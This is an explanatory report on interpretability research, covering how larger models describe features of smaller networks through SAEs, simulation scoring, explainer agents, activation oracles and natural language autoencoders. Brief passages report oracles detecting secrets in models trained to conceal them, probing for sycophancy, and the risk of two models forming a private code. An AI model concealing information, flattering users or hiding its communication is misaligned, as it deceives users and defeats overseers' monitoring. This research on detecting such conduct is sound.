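# Whether a larger model can put into words the distinctions a smaller neural network computes

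## What it means to compute a distinction and what it means to state it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs are good enough. In the process, the network learns to treat some inputs differently from others, using criteria that nobody wrote down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, point out that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability research tries to find out what it learned. Since about 2023, some of that research has used a second language model, often a much larger one, to write a short English phrase for each thing the smaller network seems to respond to. These phrases usually read well, but they may not pick out the same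 inputs as the network does.

### Activations, features and the tools that find them

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a particular input is called an activation. A language model produces a separate list for every token (a word or a piece of a word), so each activation belongs to one layer and one position in the text. Most research on the inside of networks treats a list of *d* numbers as a point in a space with *d* dimensions.

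Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and six messages from customers produce these activations:

| Message | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Complaint B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Complaint C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Thank-you note D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Thank-you note E | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Thank-you note F | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither neuron alone separates the complaints from the thank-you notes, because neuron 1 is higher for note D than for complaint B, and neuron 2 is higher for note E than for complaint A. Their sum separates the two groups with any cut-off between 2 and 4. Adding the two numbers amounts to measuring how far each point lies along the direction φ = (1, 1). For an activation *h* with any number of dimensions *d*, the same measurement is the dot product φᵀ*h* = φ₁*h*₁ + … + φ_d*h*_d, which gives the strength of φ in *h*.

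A feature is a direction of this kind, or a single neuron, whose strength varies with some property of the input. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, only for structures that also affect the network's behaviour. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, are looser and accept any single number computed from the input as a unit to explain. The looser sense is more convenient here because it leaves open whether the network uses the feature.

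Researchers moved from neurons to directions because single neurons in real networks often respond strongly to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network may encode many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. A layer's activation then extends to different degrees along thousands of directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, whose representations end up close together because they all score high on features such as furriness and pointy ears.

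The claim that features are directions is a hypothesis, and its strong form, that all features are directions, is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Some language models represent the days of the week around a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak form, that *some* features are directions, has much support and is hard to refute, since one more example never shows whether the next feature, or features in the next model, will be directions. For most of what follows, treating features as directions is a good enough approximation.

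Two tools find such directions. One is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property they have already labelled. A linear probe trained on the six messages above, with the labels "complaint" and "thank-you", could learn the direction (1, 1) and a cut-off of 3. A complicated enough probe will find patterns in noise, so its accuracy can overstate what the network computes. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does.

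A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is itself a small network, and it learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a long list. In the notation of Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, it computes

**z** = *f*(W_enc **h** + **b**_enc), and then **ĥ** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec,

where **h** is the activation, **ĥ** is the attempt to rebuild it, and **z** holds one number for each feature on the list. Training in the standard version punishes two things, the distance between **h** and **ĥ** and the total size of the numbers in **z**, so that most of them end up at zero for any one input. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the network's activation space. The lists are long: the SAEs that Meng and colleagues use have about 262,000 entries for a single layer. Not every entry deserves trust, and Barez and colleagues warn that many may be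 artefacts or have no effect on behaviour.

A researcher using a probe starts with a distinction already stated in words and looks for a direction that matches it. An SAE produces directions without labels, so someone has to describe them afterward. With a quarter of a million features per layer, there are too many to label by hand.

### Reading a distinction, using it, and saying what it is

A latent distinction is a division of inputs that a network makes internally, whether or not its output shows it. Given a feature φ and a threshold τ, the inputs with φᵀ*h* > τ fall on one side and the rest on the other. In the table, φ = (1, 1) and τ = 3 separate complaints from thank-you notes. The division is specific to a model, a layer and a set of inputs. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about directions mean little until someone specifies all three and defines the feature. They cite an older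 case where word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test ("*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?") and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

A probe may be able to detect a distinction in a network's activations, the network may use that distinction to produce its output, and someone may be able to say what the distinction is. People often infer one of these from another, but none of them guarantees either of the others.

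Take reading and using. To find out whether a network uses a direction *w*, a researcher can delete it, replacing each activation *h* with

*h* − (*h*ᵀ*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

Deleting (1, 1) from the table moves both complaint A, at (3, 1), and thank-you note D, at (2, 0), to (1, −1), so the two messages become identical at this layer. If the network had been using the difference, its behaviour should change. If nothing changes, the result is less clear, since a large network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Researchers call this procedure amnesic probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts the procedure's main lesson, that how accurately a probe decodes a property need not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

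How well a linear probe can read information from an activation doesn't always show whether the network uses that activation. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision network to count black shapes on a grid, from one to ten. They then copied activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the count changed. In one comparison, the first image held shapes A and B, and the second held only A. Copying the middle-layer activation at A's location from the first run into the second changed the count from 1 to 2. A was in both images, so that activation carried something about the total, and the network used it. Yet linear probes on the shapes' activations at those layers recovered the total poorly. In the last layers, probes at the same locations read the total with over 90% accuracy, but copying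 the activations did not change the count.

This is one small network on a synthetic task. The probes were also linear, so "poorly readable" may only mean that the middle layers store the count nonlinearly. The late-layer result does not depend on this, because the count was plainly present there and swapping it had no effect on the answer.

Stating a distinction raises a different difficulty, because people can describe what a network computes in the wrong terms. Researchers trained a language model on records of games of Othello, a board game, and then probed it for the colour of the stone on each square. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes for "black" against "white" reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for "mine" against "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move, reached 99% in the middle of the network. The network had been tracking the board all along,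 but the researchers' first pair of words didn't fit the distinction it was using, since "mine" means "black" when black is to move and "white" when white is.

An articulation is a verbal statement that lets someone without access to the network divide inputs the same way the network does. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) formalize this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* by treating an explanation *E* as standing for a set of strings, written ⟦*E*⟧. They count *E* as correct for a neuron if the neuron is active on exactly those test strings that belong to ⟦*E*⟧. An explanation can therefore fail by including strings that don't activate the neuron or by leaving out strings that do.

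The definition is more precise than the language it applies to. Huang and colleagues note that English speakers disagree on whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, so an explanation sometimes needs its own explanation. Two careful readers of a vague phrase will sort some inputs differently, so articulation is a matter of degree. Some distinctions may also be impossible to articulate. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description, so a network could compute and use distinctions that no short phrase describes.

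### Subject, explainer and capacity gap

The subject model is the network whose distinctions are being described; some papers call it the target or the donor. The explainer is the model that writes the description. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* uses the terms "subject" and "explainer" and reports explanations that GPT-4 wrote for about 300,000 neurons of the far smaller GPT-2 XL. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on that work, says the subject is typically small. The subject can also be as large as the explainer, since explainers that take activations as input usually start out as copies of the subject, according to Barez and colleagues.

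The capacity gap is the difference in size or ability between the explainer and the subject, with the explainer as the larger of the two unless stated otherwise. The phrase has an older and nearly opposite use in knowledge distillation, where engineers train a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". There it refers to a student too small to learn from its teacher, a problem that *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found with image classifiers. In this report, "gap" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

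Parameter count is the simplest measure of a model's size and is easy to report, but it explains little by itself. Meng and colleagues use three versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, so the largest has 27 times as many as the smallest.

General ability covers a model's knowledge, how well it follows instructions and how reliably it finds patterns in a set of examples. It tends to rise with size within a family of models, but it also depends on training data and method, so a recent small model can outperform an older large one. An explainer that works from example texts, as GPT-4 did, relies mostly on general ability.

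The two models' internal representations also differ. Two networks can hold the same information along unrelated directions, in spaces with different numbers of dimensions. A direction taken from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma has no meaning in the 27-billion-parameter model's space until it is translated. To translate between models, Meng and colleagues ran the same text through both and fitted a single linear map (plus a constant) from one set of activations to the other. They matched layers at similar relative depth, the seventh in the smallest model and the sixteenth in the largest. The map reduced the mismatch between representations without changing either model's size or ability.

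A larger explainer may be more capable but less similar to the subject model, and these differences can have opposite effects on how well it explains the subject. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a trained copy of the subject explained it better than other models did, even more capable ones, and that explainers more similar to the subject were better at explaining its features. Whether a larger explainer helps at all depends partly on how far that result generalises. Dissimilarity should matter much less for an explainer that reads only example texts, because it receives no activation vectors from the subject.

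### A feature for late refunds

For example, a small network that reads messages to an online shop might have a feature that fires only when a customer asks for a refund more than 30 days after buying. A feature fires when its strength passes the threshold. This one fires on "I bought these headphones ten weeks ago and I want my money back", but not on "The kettle came on Tuesday, please refund it" or "Six weeks in and I still love the kettle". A much larger model, given the messages on which the feature fires most strongly, might describe the feature as "refund requests".

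Every message in the explainer's input is a refund request, and the customers ask for their money in similar words. The delay is harder to spot because customers indicate it in different ways. One counts weeks, another mentions a birthday, and a third gives only an order date, so the reader has to calculate the delay. The input also includes no refund requests on which the feature stays off, so nothing in it contradicts the shorter phrase.

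But a person who had only that phrase would misclassify Tuesday's kettle. The description is true of every message the explainer saw, yet it doesn't separate messages the way the network does. How much this counts against the description depends on which messages a test includes. Oikarinen and colleagues give a similar example, a neuron that fires on pets. It responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" is correct for all six, so it doesn't separate the pictures that activate the neuron from those that don't. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same fault in real descriptions, which were too broad or too weak at telling one feature from another.

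The explainer in the refund case had the concept of a deadline, since any current language model can discuss a 30-day return policy at length. Its general ability also far exceeds the small network's. Its answer is still too broad because having a concept is different from recognizing that it governs a particular set of messages.

Even a better answer would need checking. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days and extends the limit to 60 days in December. The phrases "refund requests made more than 30 days after purchase" and "refund requests that the shop will turn down for lateness" then pick out the same messages for most of the year, but only the first covers a December request made 45 days after purchase. The first phrase is correct here by stipulation, because the example is invented. To find out which phrase describes a real feature, someone would have to find such a message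 and see whether the feature fires.

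## Describing a feature from the inputs that activate it

The most common way to describe a feature is to collect text that activates it and look for what the passages have in common. Researchers used to do this by hand. When the process is automated, a language model reads the passages and writes the description, and a second step scores it. Because the language model needs only text and a few numbers, this method works for any network whose activations researchers can record.

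### From a corpus to a phrase

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version of the procedure at EleutherAI, a research group, and describe it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of general text through the subject in blocks of 256 and recorded where and how strongly each SAE feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired and listed the strengths after each passage. They then gave the passages to Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and asked it to describe the pattern concisely. Their subjects were much smaller, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Describing a million features this way costs about $200.

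One feature in the paper fires in passages such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer's description of it begins "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also mentions returns and reversals. It would be hard to tell from this description alone whether the feature fires on "advance".

The choice of corpus and passage length limits what the explainer can find. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% of the features never fired in the 10 million tokens, so the explainer had no passages from which to describe them. That share fell to 1% when Paulo and colleagues switched to text closer to what the SAE was trained on. They also expect poor descriptions of features that depend on long contexts. The late-refund feature could be one of these. If a customer gives the order date in the first sentence and asks for the money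 back a hundred words later, a 32-token passage that includes the request will leave out the date.

### Scoring a description by simulation

OpenAI's 2023 study introduced the standard way to score the result. A second model, the simulator, receives the description and a passage, but none of the real activations. It predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations *a* and the predicted ones *s*:

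score = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²],

where *ā* and *s̄* are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to it.

Take the late-refund feature, the description "refund requests", and the message "Bought last winter, refund please". Ignoring the comma, the message has five tokens:

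| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 0 | 0 |
| last | 0 | 0 |
| winter | 1 | 0 |
| refund | 6 | 8 |
| please | 3 | 2 |

The real and predicted values both average 2. The products of their deviations from that average sum to 34, and the squared deviations sum to 26 for the real values and 48 for the predicted ones. The score is 34 / √(26 × 48), or about 0.96, even though the description leaves out the delay. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

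### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2 XL

OpenAI used GPT-4 both to explain what each neuron responds to and to predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. According to Bau Lab, the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly, since this worked better than showing random ones. They reported scores on a mix of top-activating and random texts, because neurons fire so rarely that random texts alone would often contain no activations to predict.

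Most of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were "not very interesting". The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. The neurons themselves probably account for some of the low scores, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no short description. OpenAI tested this by searching for directions that would be easier to describe, alternately writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it. The directions found in layer 10 averaged 0.718. But this procedure selects for directions that are easy to describe, so it doesn't show that the network uses them.

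The study also varied the size of each model. Scores rose slowly with the capability of the explainer, and GPT-4 still did worse than people. Scores fell sharply as the subject grew, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. If both trends had continued, explainers would have had to improve quickly to keep scores from falling as subjects grew.

Even the highest scores overstated how well the descriptions matched the neurons. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored 0.8 or more and tested them on new sentences. The neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among the 300,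 the simulation score barely correlated with accuracy on the new test (−0.1), though the narrow range of scores, from 0.8 to 1, would tend to weaken any correlation.

### SAE features and the levelling off of explainer size

Paulo and colleagues repeated the exercise on SAE features, which scored much higher than neurons. They also replaced simulation with tests that need less compute. In most of these, a model used the description to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. On a set of more than 500 features, larger explainers did better, but descriptions by Claude Sonnet 3.5 did not score much higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model. Both models' descriptions scored about as well as a human's.

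Explainers appear to have caught up with people between 2023 and 2025, though the comparison is loose because both the units being described and the scoring had changed. The human baseline may also rest on few descriptions. In an earlier version of this work, a 2024 EleutherAI blog post, the models described 350 features and one of the researchers described 35. Paulo and colleagues also note that Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it, since they had tuned theirs for Llama.

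Showing the explainer more passages also raised scores only slightly, and asking it to reason step by step made no significant difference. EleutherAI had found in 2024 that extra information could make descriptions vaguer, because the models focused on irrelevant details. Scores may have plateaued because a 70-billion-parameter model already extracts most of what the passages contain, or because of a limit on what the scoring model can detect. These results don't show which.

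Training can also substitute for size. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the lab Transluce released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, along with the explainer model they trained to write them. The explainer has 8 billion parameters, the same as the model it describes, and they report that its descriptions match a human expert's on automated metrics. Their method generates several candidate descriptions per neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared Transluce's descriptions with single-attempt ones by GPT-4o mini. They had a model write sentences that fitted each description and neutral ones that didn't, then checked whether the neuron fired more strongly on the first group. Transluce's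 descriptions passed for 89.8% of neurons and the single attempts for 85.6%. The test is lenient, since a description like "refund requests" could pass for a neuron that fires only on late refunds if even one of the sentences happened to involve a late refund.

### What the passages leave undecided

As the late-refund example showed, activating passages alone can't rule out a description that is too broad. A larger explainer may guess better, since it has learned more about which distinctions matter to shops. But if it describes a pattern that the passages share by accident, its input contains no evidence of the mistake.

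The score may not reveal the error either. Suppose we add a second passage, "Simmer the sauce until thick", to the test in the table. The feature stays at 0 on all five new tokens, and the simulator, using the description "refund requests", also predicts 0. The score over all ten tokens is still 0.96. If the second passage is instead "Bought this morning, refund please", the feature again stays at 0, but the simulator predicts 8 on "refund" and 2 on "please", as before. The score over the ten tokens then falls to 0.58.

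Random passages rarely reveal that a description is too broad, because few of them contain the near misses that would expose the error. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The 2023 scores used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The description would therefore get a perfect score almost every time, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it covers.

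Showing the explainer only the strongest activations can also make descriptions too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If "don't stop" activates it more strongly, the top passages may contain no examples of "won't", so the explainer may leave it out. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from top passages were better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions written from passages across the whole range of strengths covered more of the weaker activations, but some became too broad to be useful.

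It may sometimes be right to leave weak activations out of a description. EleutherAI suggests that they are often less related to the "true" feature, especially in smaller SAEs. Deciding whether to include them means choosing the firing threshold τ, and the passages don't determine that choice either.

Newer studies choose their sample passages more carefully. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of the passages that activate the feature most strongly and five from each quarter of the activation range. Two models from different companies write descriptions and test each other's. The test includes passages on which the feature is off but another feature with a similar direction fires, which are harder to tell apart from activating passages than random text is. But the explainer still receives only activating passages, so it has to guess where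 the feature stops firing before the test can check that guess.

### Explainers that run their own experiments

One way around this is to let the explainer choose new inputs. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions scored higher when it proposed possible counterexamples and revised the description after seeing how the neuron responded. MAIA, an early agent, did something similar for image networks, generating and editing pictures to test its hypotheses.

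Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent that describes SAE features by proposing and testing hypotheses. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes several hypotheses. For each one, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature, runs it through the subject model, and accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis. Neuronpedia, a public database of feature descriptions, described one feature as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and ended with a description limited to "can't".

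The researchers compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method in twelve settings, four layers in each of three subject models. They used GPT-5 as the explainer for both, so its size can't account for any difference in results. They asked a model to write new sentences from each description and counted how many made the feature fire at more than half its strongest known level. Averaged over the twelve settings, that share was about 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 for SAGE. Simulation scores improved less, from a range of 0.52–0.70 to one of 0.65–0.83, and in one setting they didn't change. The comparison covers only 120 features. The sentence-writing measure also favours narrow descriptions, since a description that names one reliable trigger can get a perfect score while leaving out many others.

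In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model read a description and write some prompts that should activate the feature and some closely related ones that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so a description has to do well on both. On 100 features of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, their agent, DAFI, scored 91.4% and SAGE scored 78.3%. DAFI's descriptions scored 82.1% before any refinement, so only part of its lead comes from running experiments. A description that is too broad will produce prompts that fail to activate the feature. One that is too narrow is harder to catch, because it loses points only if the prompts meant to leave the feature inactive happen to include a trigger it left out.

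These agents use a lot of tokens. DAFI uses about 758,000 per feature, though that includes describing the feature's effects, while EleutherAI's 2024 pipeline needed about 1,000 to write a description. Running DAFI on one layer with 262,000 features would take roughly 200 billion tokens. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that a few rounds of revision are enough to improve on one-pass descriptions, which may reduce the number of tokens needed. For now, agents are practical for a small set of features that someone already cares about, and one-pass descriptions remain the realistic option for whole SAEs.

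A better explainer can't help when the feature itself is flawed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort failures by source in *DECODE*. The explainer may miss a pattern in spelling, such as a shared word ending, or in context, such as a topic or tone. The SAE may also have produced a feature that fires on unrelated passages, or split one concept arbitrarily between two features. All four can lead to the same low score. Kim and colleagues treat agreement between descriptions from three explainers as a sign of reliability, but note that the explainers may share biases. They leave the final judgement to a person.

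### Describing what a feature does to the output

Some features have no simple pattern in their inputs. EleutherAI describes one in Pythia, a small language model, that fires on a jumble of prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. Llama 3 70B first described it as "various function words and punctuation marks". The tokens it makes more likely to come next were far more informative. They were "her", "she", "herself" and other words for a female subject. Llama revised its description when given that list.

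Gur-Arieh and colleagues built two methods on this idea. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the subject uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word, and takes the words with the highest and lowest scores. The second strengthens the feature while the subject processes random text and records which words become more or less likely. An explainer then turns either word list into a description. To test a description, the researchers strengthened the feature while the subject wrote text, then asked a judge model to use only the description to tell that text from two decoys. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on activating passages and 56.5% with descriptions based on the first method. Guessing would give 33.3%. Descriptions based on passages were better at predicting what activates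 a feature, and combining all three sources generally did best.

A feature's effect on the model's output can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never activated on Neuronpedia's corpus and built prompts from the words each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of such features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, but only 9% of those in the MLP blocks inside the layers.

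Describing a feature by its effect on the next word could matter more as subjects become more capable. Paulo and colleagues argue that describing a feature by its inputs means approximating everything the subject computes before that point. This may be very hard if the task is difficult, though the feature's effect may still be simple. Describing effects works less well for features whose effects don't correspond to particular words, such as those that track position in a text.

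A feature's input and output often differ in meaning, so a description of the output can't replace a description of the input. Among features for which DAFI found reliable descriptions of both, Liu and colleagues judged the two meanings to be different in 70.7% of cases. They give the example of a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The description "cats" would pass a test based only on what activates the feature but fail a test based on the feature's effects, and the reverse is true of "affectionate words".

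## Training a model to read activations directly

An explainer that works from passages never receives the activation it is supposed to describe. Another method puts the activation itself into the explainer's input, where a word would normally go, and has the explainer answer in ordinary text. An explainer trained to do this is called a verbalizer. It can describe a feature direction, as in the last section, or what the subject represents at one point in a particular text.

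### Putting a vector where a word would go

A language model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The later layers work only on vectors, so a vector from another source can take a token's place if it has the right number of dimensions. The researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder, such as "Layer 18: ? Is this a positive sentiment?", and inserts the activation at the position of the first question mark.

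There are two common ways to insert it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, multiply the activation by a fixed constant and use it in place of the placeholder's embedding. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wait until the explainer's second layer has run and then add the activation to what the explainer already holds at that position:

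**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖,

where **v** is the subject's activation, **h** is the explainer's own activation at the placeholder, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If **h** is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation **v** = (0, 20) then shrinks to (0, 5), and the result is (3, 9).

This rescaling lets one explainer accept vectors of very different sizes, but it discards the length of **v**. In the table of six messages, complaint C is at (2, 2) and thank-you note F is at (1, 1). They point in the same direction, so the explainer would receive the same input for both. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and rarely point in exactly the same direction, so the loss is usually much smaller.

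Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried both methods on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Every run that replaced the embedding did significantly worse, though this was not a controlled comparison. The researchers suspect this is because a middle-layer activation looks very different from the vectors the model normally has before its first layer. Increasing the strength of the inserted vector raised the score on a test for invented details from 79% to 85% (higher is better).

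### When the two models have different dimensions

If the explainer starts as a copy of the subject, their activations have the same number of dimensions. If it is a larger model, they usually don't, and the activation first has to go through a learned linear map, like the one that Meng and colleagues fitted between Gemma models:

**g** = *A***h** + **c**.

For a subject with *d*_S dimensions and an explainer with *d*_E, the matrix *A* has *d*_E rows and *d*_S columns. One way to fit *A* and **c** is to choose the values that minimise

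Σ ‖*A***h**ᵢ + **c** − **g**ᵢ‖²,

where **h**ᵢ and **g**ᵢ are the two models' activations at the same point in the same text.

Unlike a map into a smaller space, a map into a larger one can keep every difference between the subject's activations. But the fit above preserves directions that help predict the larger model's activations, and can lose others. Suppose the small shop model separates late refund requests from prompt ones along some direction, and nothing in the larger model's activations at the matched layer varies with lateness. The fitted map may then send that direction close to zero, so that the explainer receives nearly the same vector for both kinds of request. Training the map together with the explainer to describe activations could avoid this, but it would require activations whose correct descriptions are already known.

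### From untrained models to trained ones

The earliest versions used no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert an activation into a template prompt and let an unmodified language model continue the text. This sometimes works, but the model was never trained to read a middle-layer activation in place of a word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a copy of the subject model as a verbalizer without further training, it produced nonsense. Karvonen and colleagues describe a later tool, built partly on Patchscopes, whose developers had to tune the insertion strength for each task over about 100 trial runs.

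LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in late 2024, trains the explainer on questions with known answers. Each synthetic training conversation begins with a system prompt, an instruction for how the assistant should behave, such as "Talk like a pirate." The subject processes the conversation, and the explainer receives some of the subject's activations along with a question like "What is the assistant's tone?" The correct answer comes from the system prompt.

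Karvonen and colleagues extended this approach and called the resulting explainers activation oracles. They trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | What the oracle has to produce | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about system prompts | A short answer, such as "Formal and professional" | The system prompt |
| Classification | Yes or no, for example to "Is this statement true?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
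| Context prediction | Up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations | The text itself |

The activations came from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the subject's layers. An oracle could receive a single activation or a sequence of them. Training took only 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.

They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. In one set, 20 versions of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model each produced hints about a secret word without using the word itself. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma, and the word appeared nowhere in the prompts. It identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another set, where the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared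 with 52% for the best such method.

### Where the correct answers come from

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that researchers can train all supervised verbalizers only on questions whose answers they can obtain, so the training data are narrow and the verbalizers must generalise to answer any other question. Every answer in the oracle's training data comes from a text or from a label attached to one. The training therefore rewards the explainer for recovering what the text says, even where the subject computes something else from it.

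In the late-refund example, a researcher could easily label messages as refund requests or not and train an explainer to answer that question. But to train it to say that the subject separates late requests from prompt ones, the researcher would already have to know that the subject does this. The method can describe an unknown distinction only if the explainer generalizes from known ones. In the secret-word test, the oracle failed about four times out of five, but its successes are evidence of some generalization because it could not have found the word by reconstructing the prompt.

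An explainer can also take a shortcut called text inversion, in which it reconstructs the words near the activation and answers from those, as anyone reading the text could. To make this harder, Bauer and colleagues built a new set of questions from the subject's own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The explainer had to answer it using only activations from the first part. The correct answer came from what the subject went on to write, which is closer to what the subject was computing than a label on someone else's text.

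Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where 0 is chance. Further changes, including reading five neighbouring layers at once, raised it to 0.435. The improved oracle's answers still often contain made-up details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight responses agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only about a fifth of the cases still had an answer.

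Bauer and colleagues also found a case where the oracle's answers left out information it had picked up from the subject's activations. They asked the original oracle whether the subject was being sycophantic, or telling users what they wanted to hear. Its answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it tended to say "No" whatever the question. But in about 83% of comparisons between a sycophantic case and a non-sycophantic one, it leaned more towards "Yes" on the sycophantic case.

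### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that needs no correct answers for its main stage of training. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain much of the original's information, though it may still be false.

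The verbalizer has the same architecture as the subject. It receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is a copy of the subject cut off after layer *l*, the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into the guess. Training tries to minimise the average squared error,

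*L* = E[‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²],

where **h** is the real activation, *z* is the description, AR(*z*) is the rebuilt activation, and the average E runs over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each.

The two halves learn from this error in different ways. For the reconstructor, the problem is ordinary regression. It has a description as input and a known activation as the target, so each training step adjusts its parameters to bring its guess closer to the target. The verbalizer is harder to train because its output is a string of words, and there is no smooth path from the error back through a choice of words. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. For each activation, it writes a group of candidate descriptions, and each one earns the reward

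*r* = −‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖².

Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that earn higher rewards than others in the group. Both updates use the same batch, and the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer.

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code in which odd strings of words stand for particular activations. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the way it wrote at the start. They also gave both models a warm start, a round of supervised training before the main stage. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, recorded the subject's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do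 the reverse. Opus wrote its summaries as short paragraphs with bold headings, and the verbalizer's descriptions keep that style to the end of training.

To measure how well the rebuilding works, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / E[‖**h** − **h̄**‖²],

where **h̄** is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6–0.8. The score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount.

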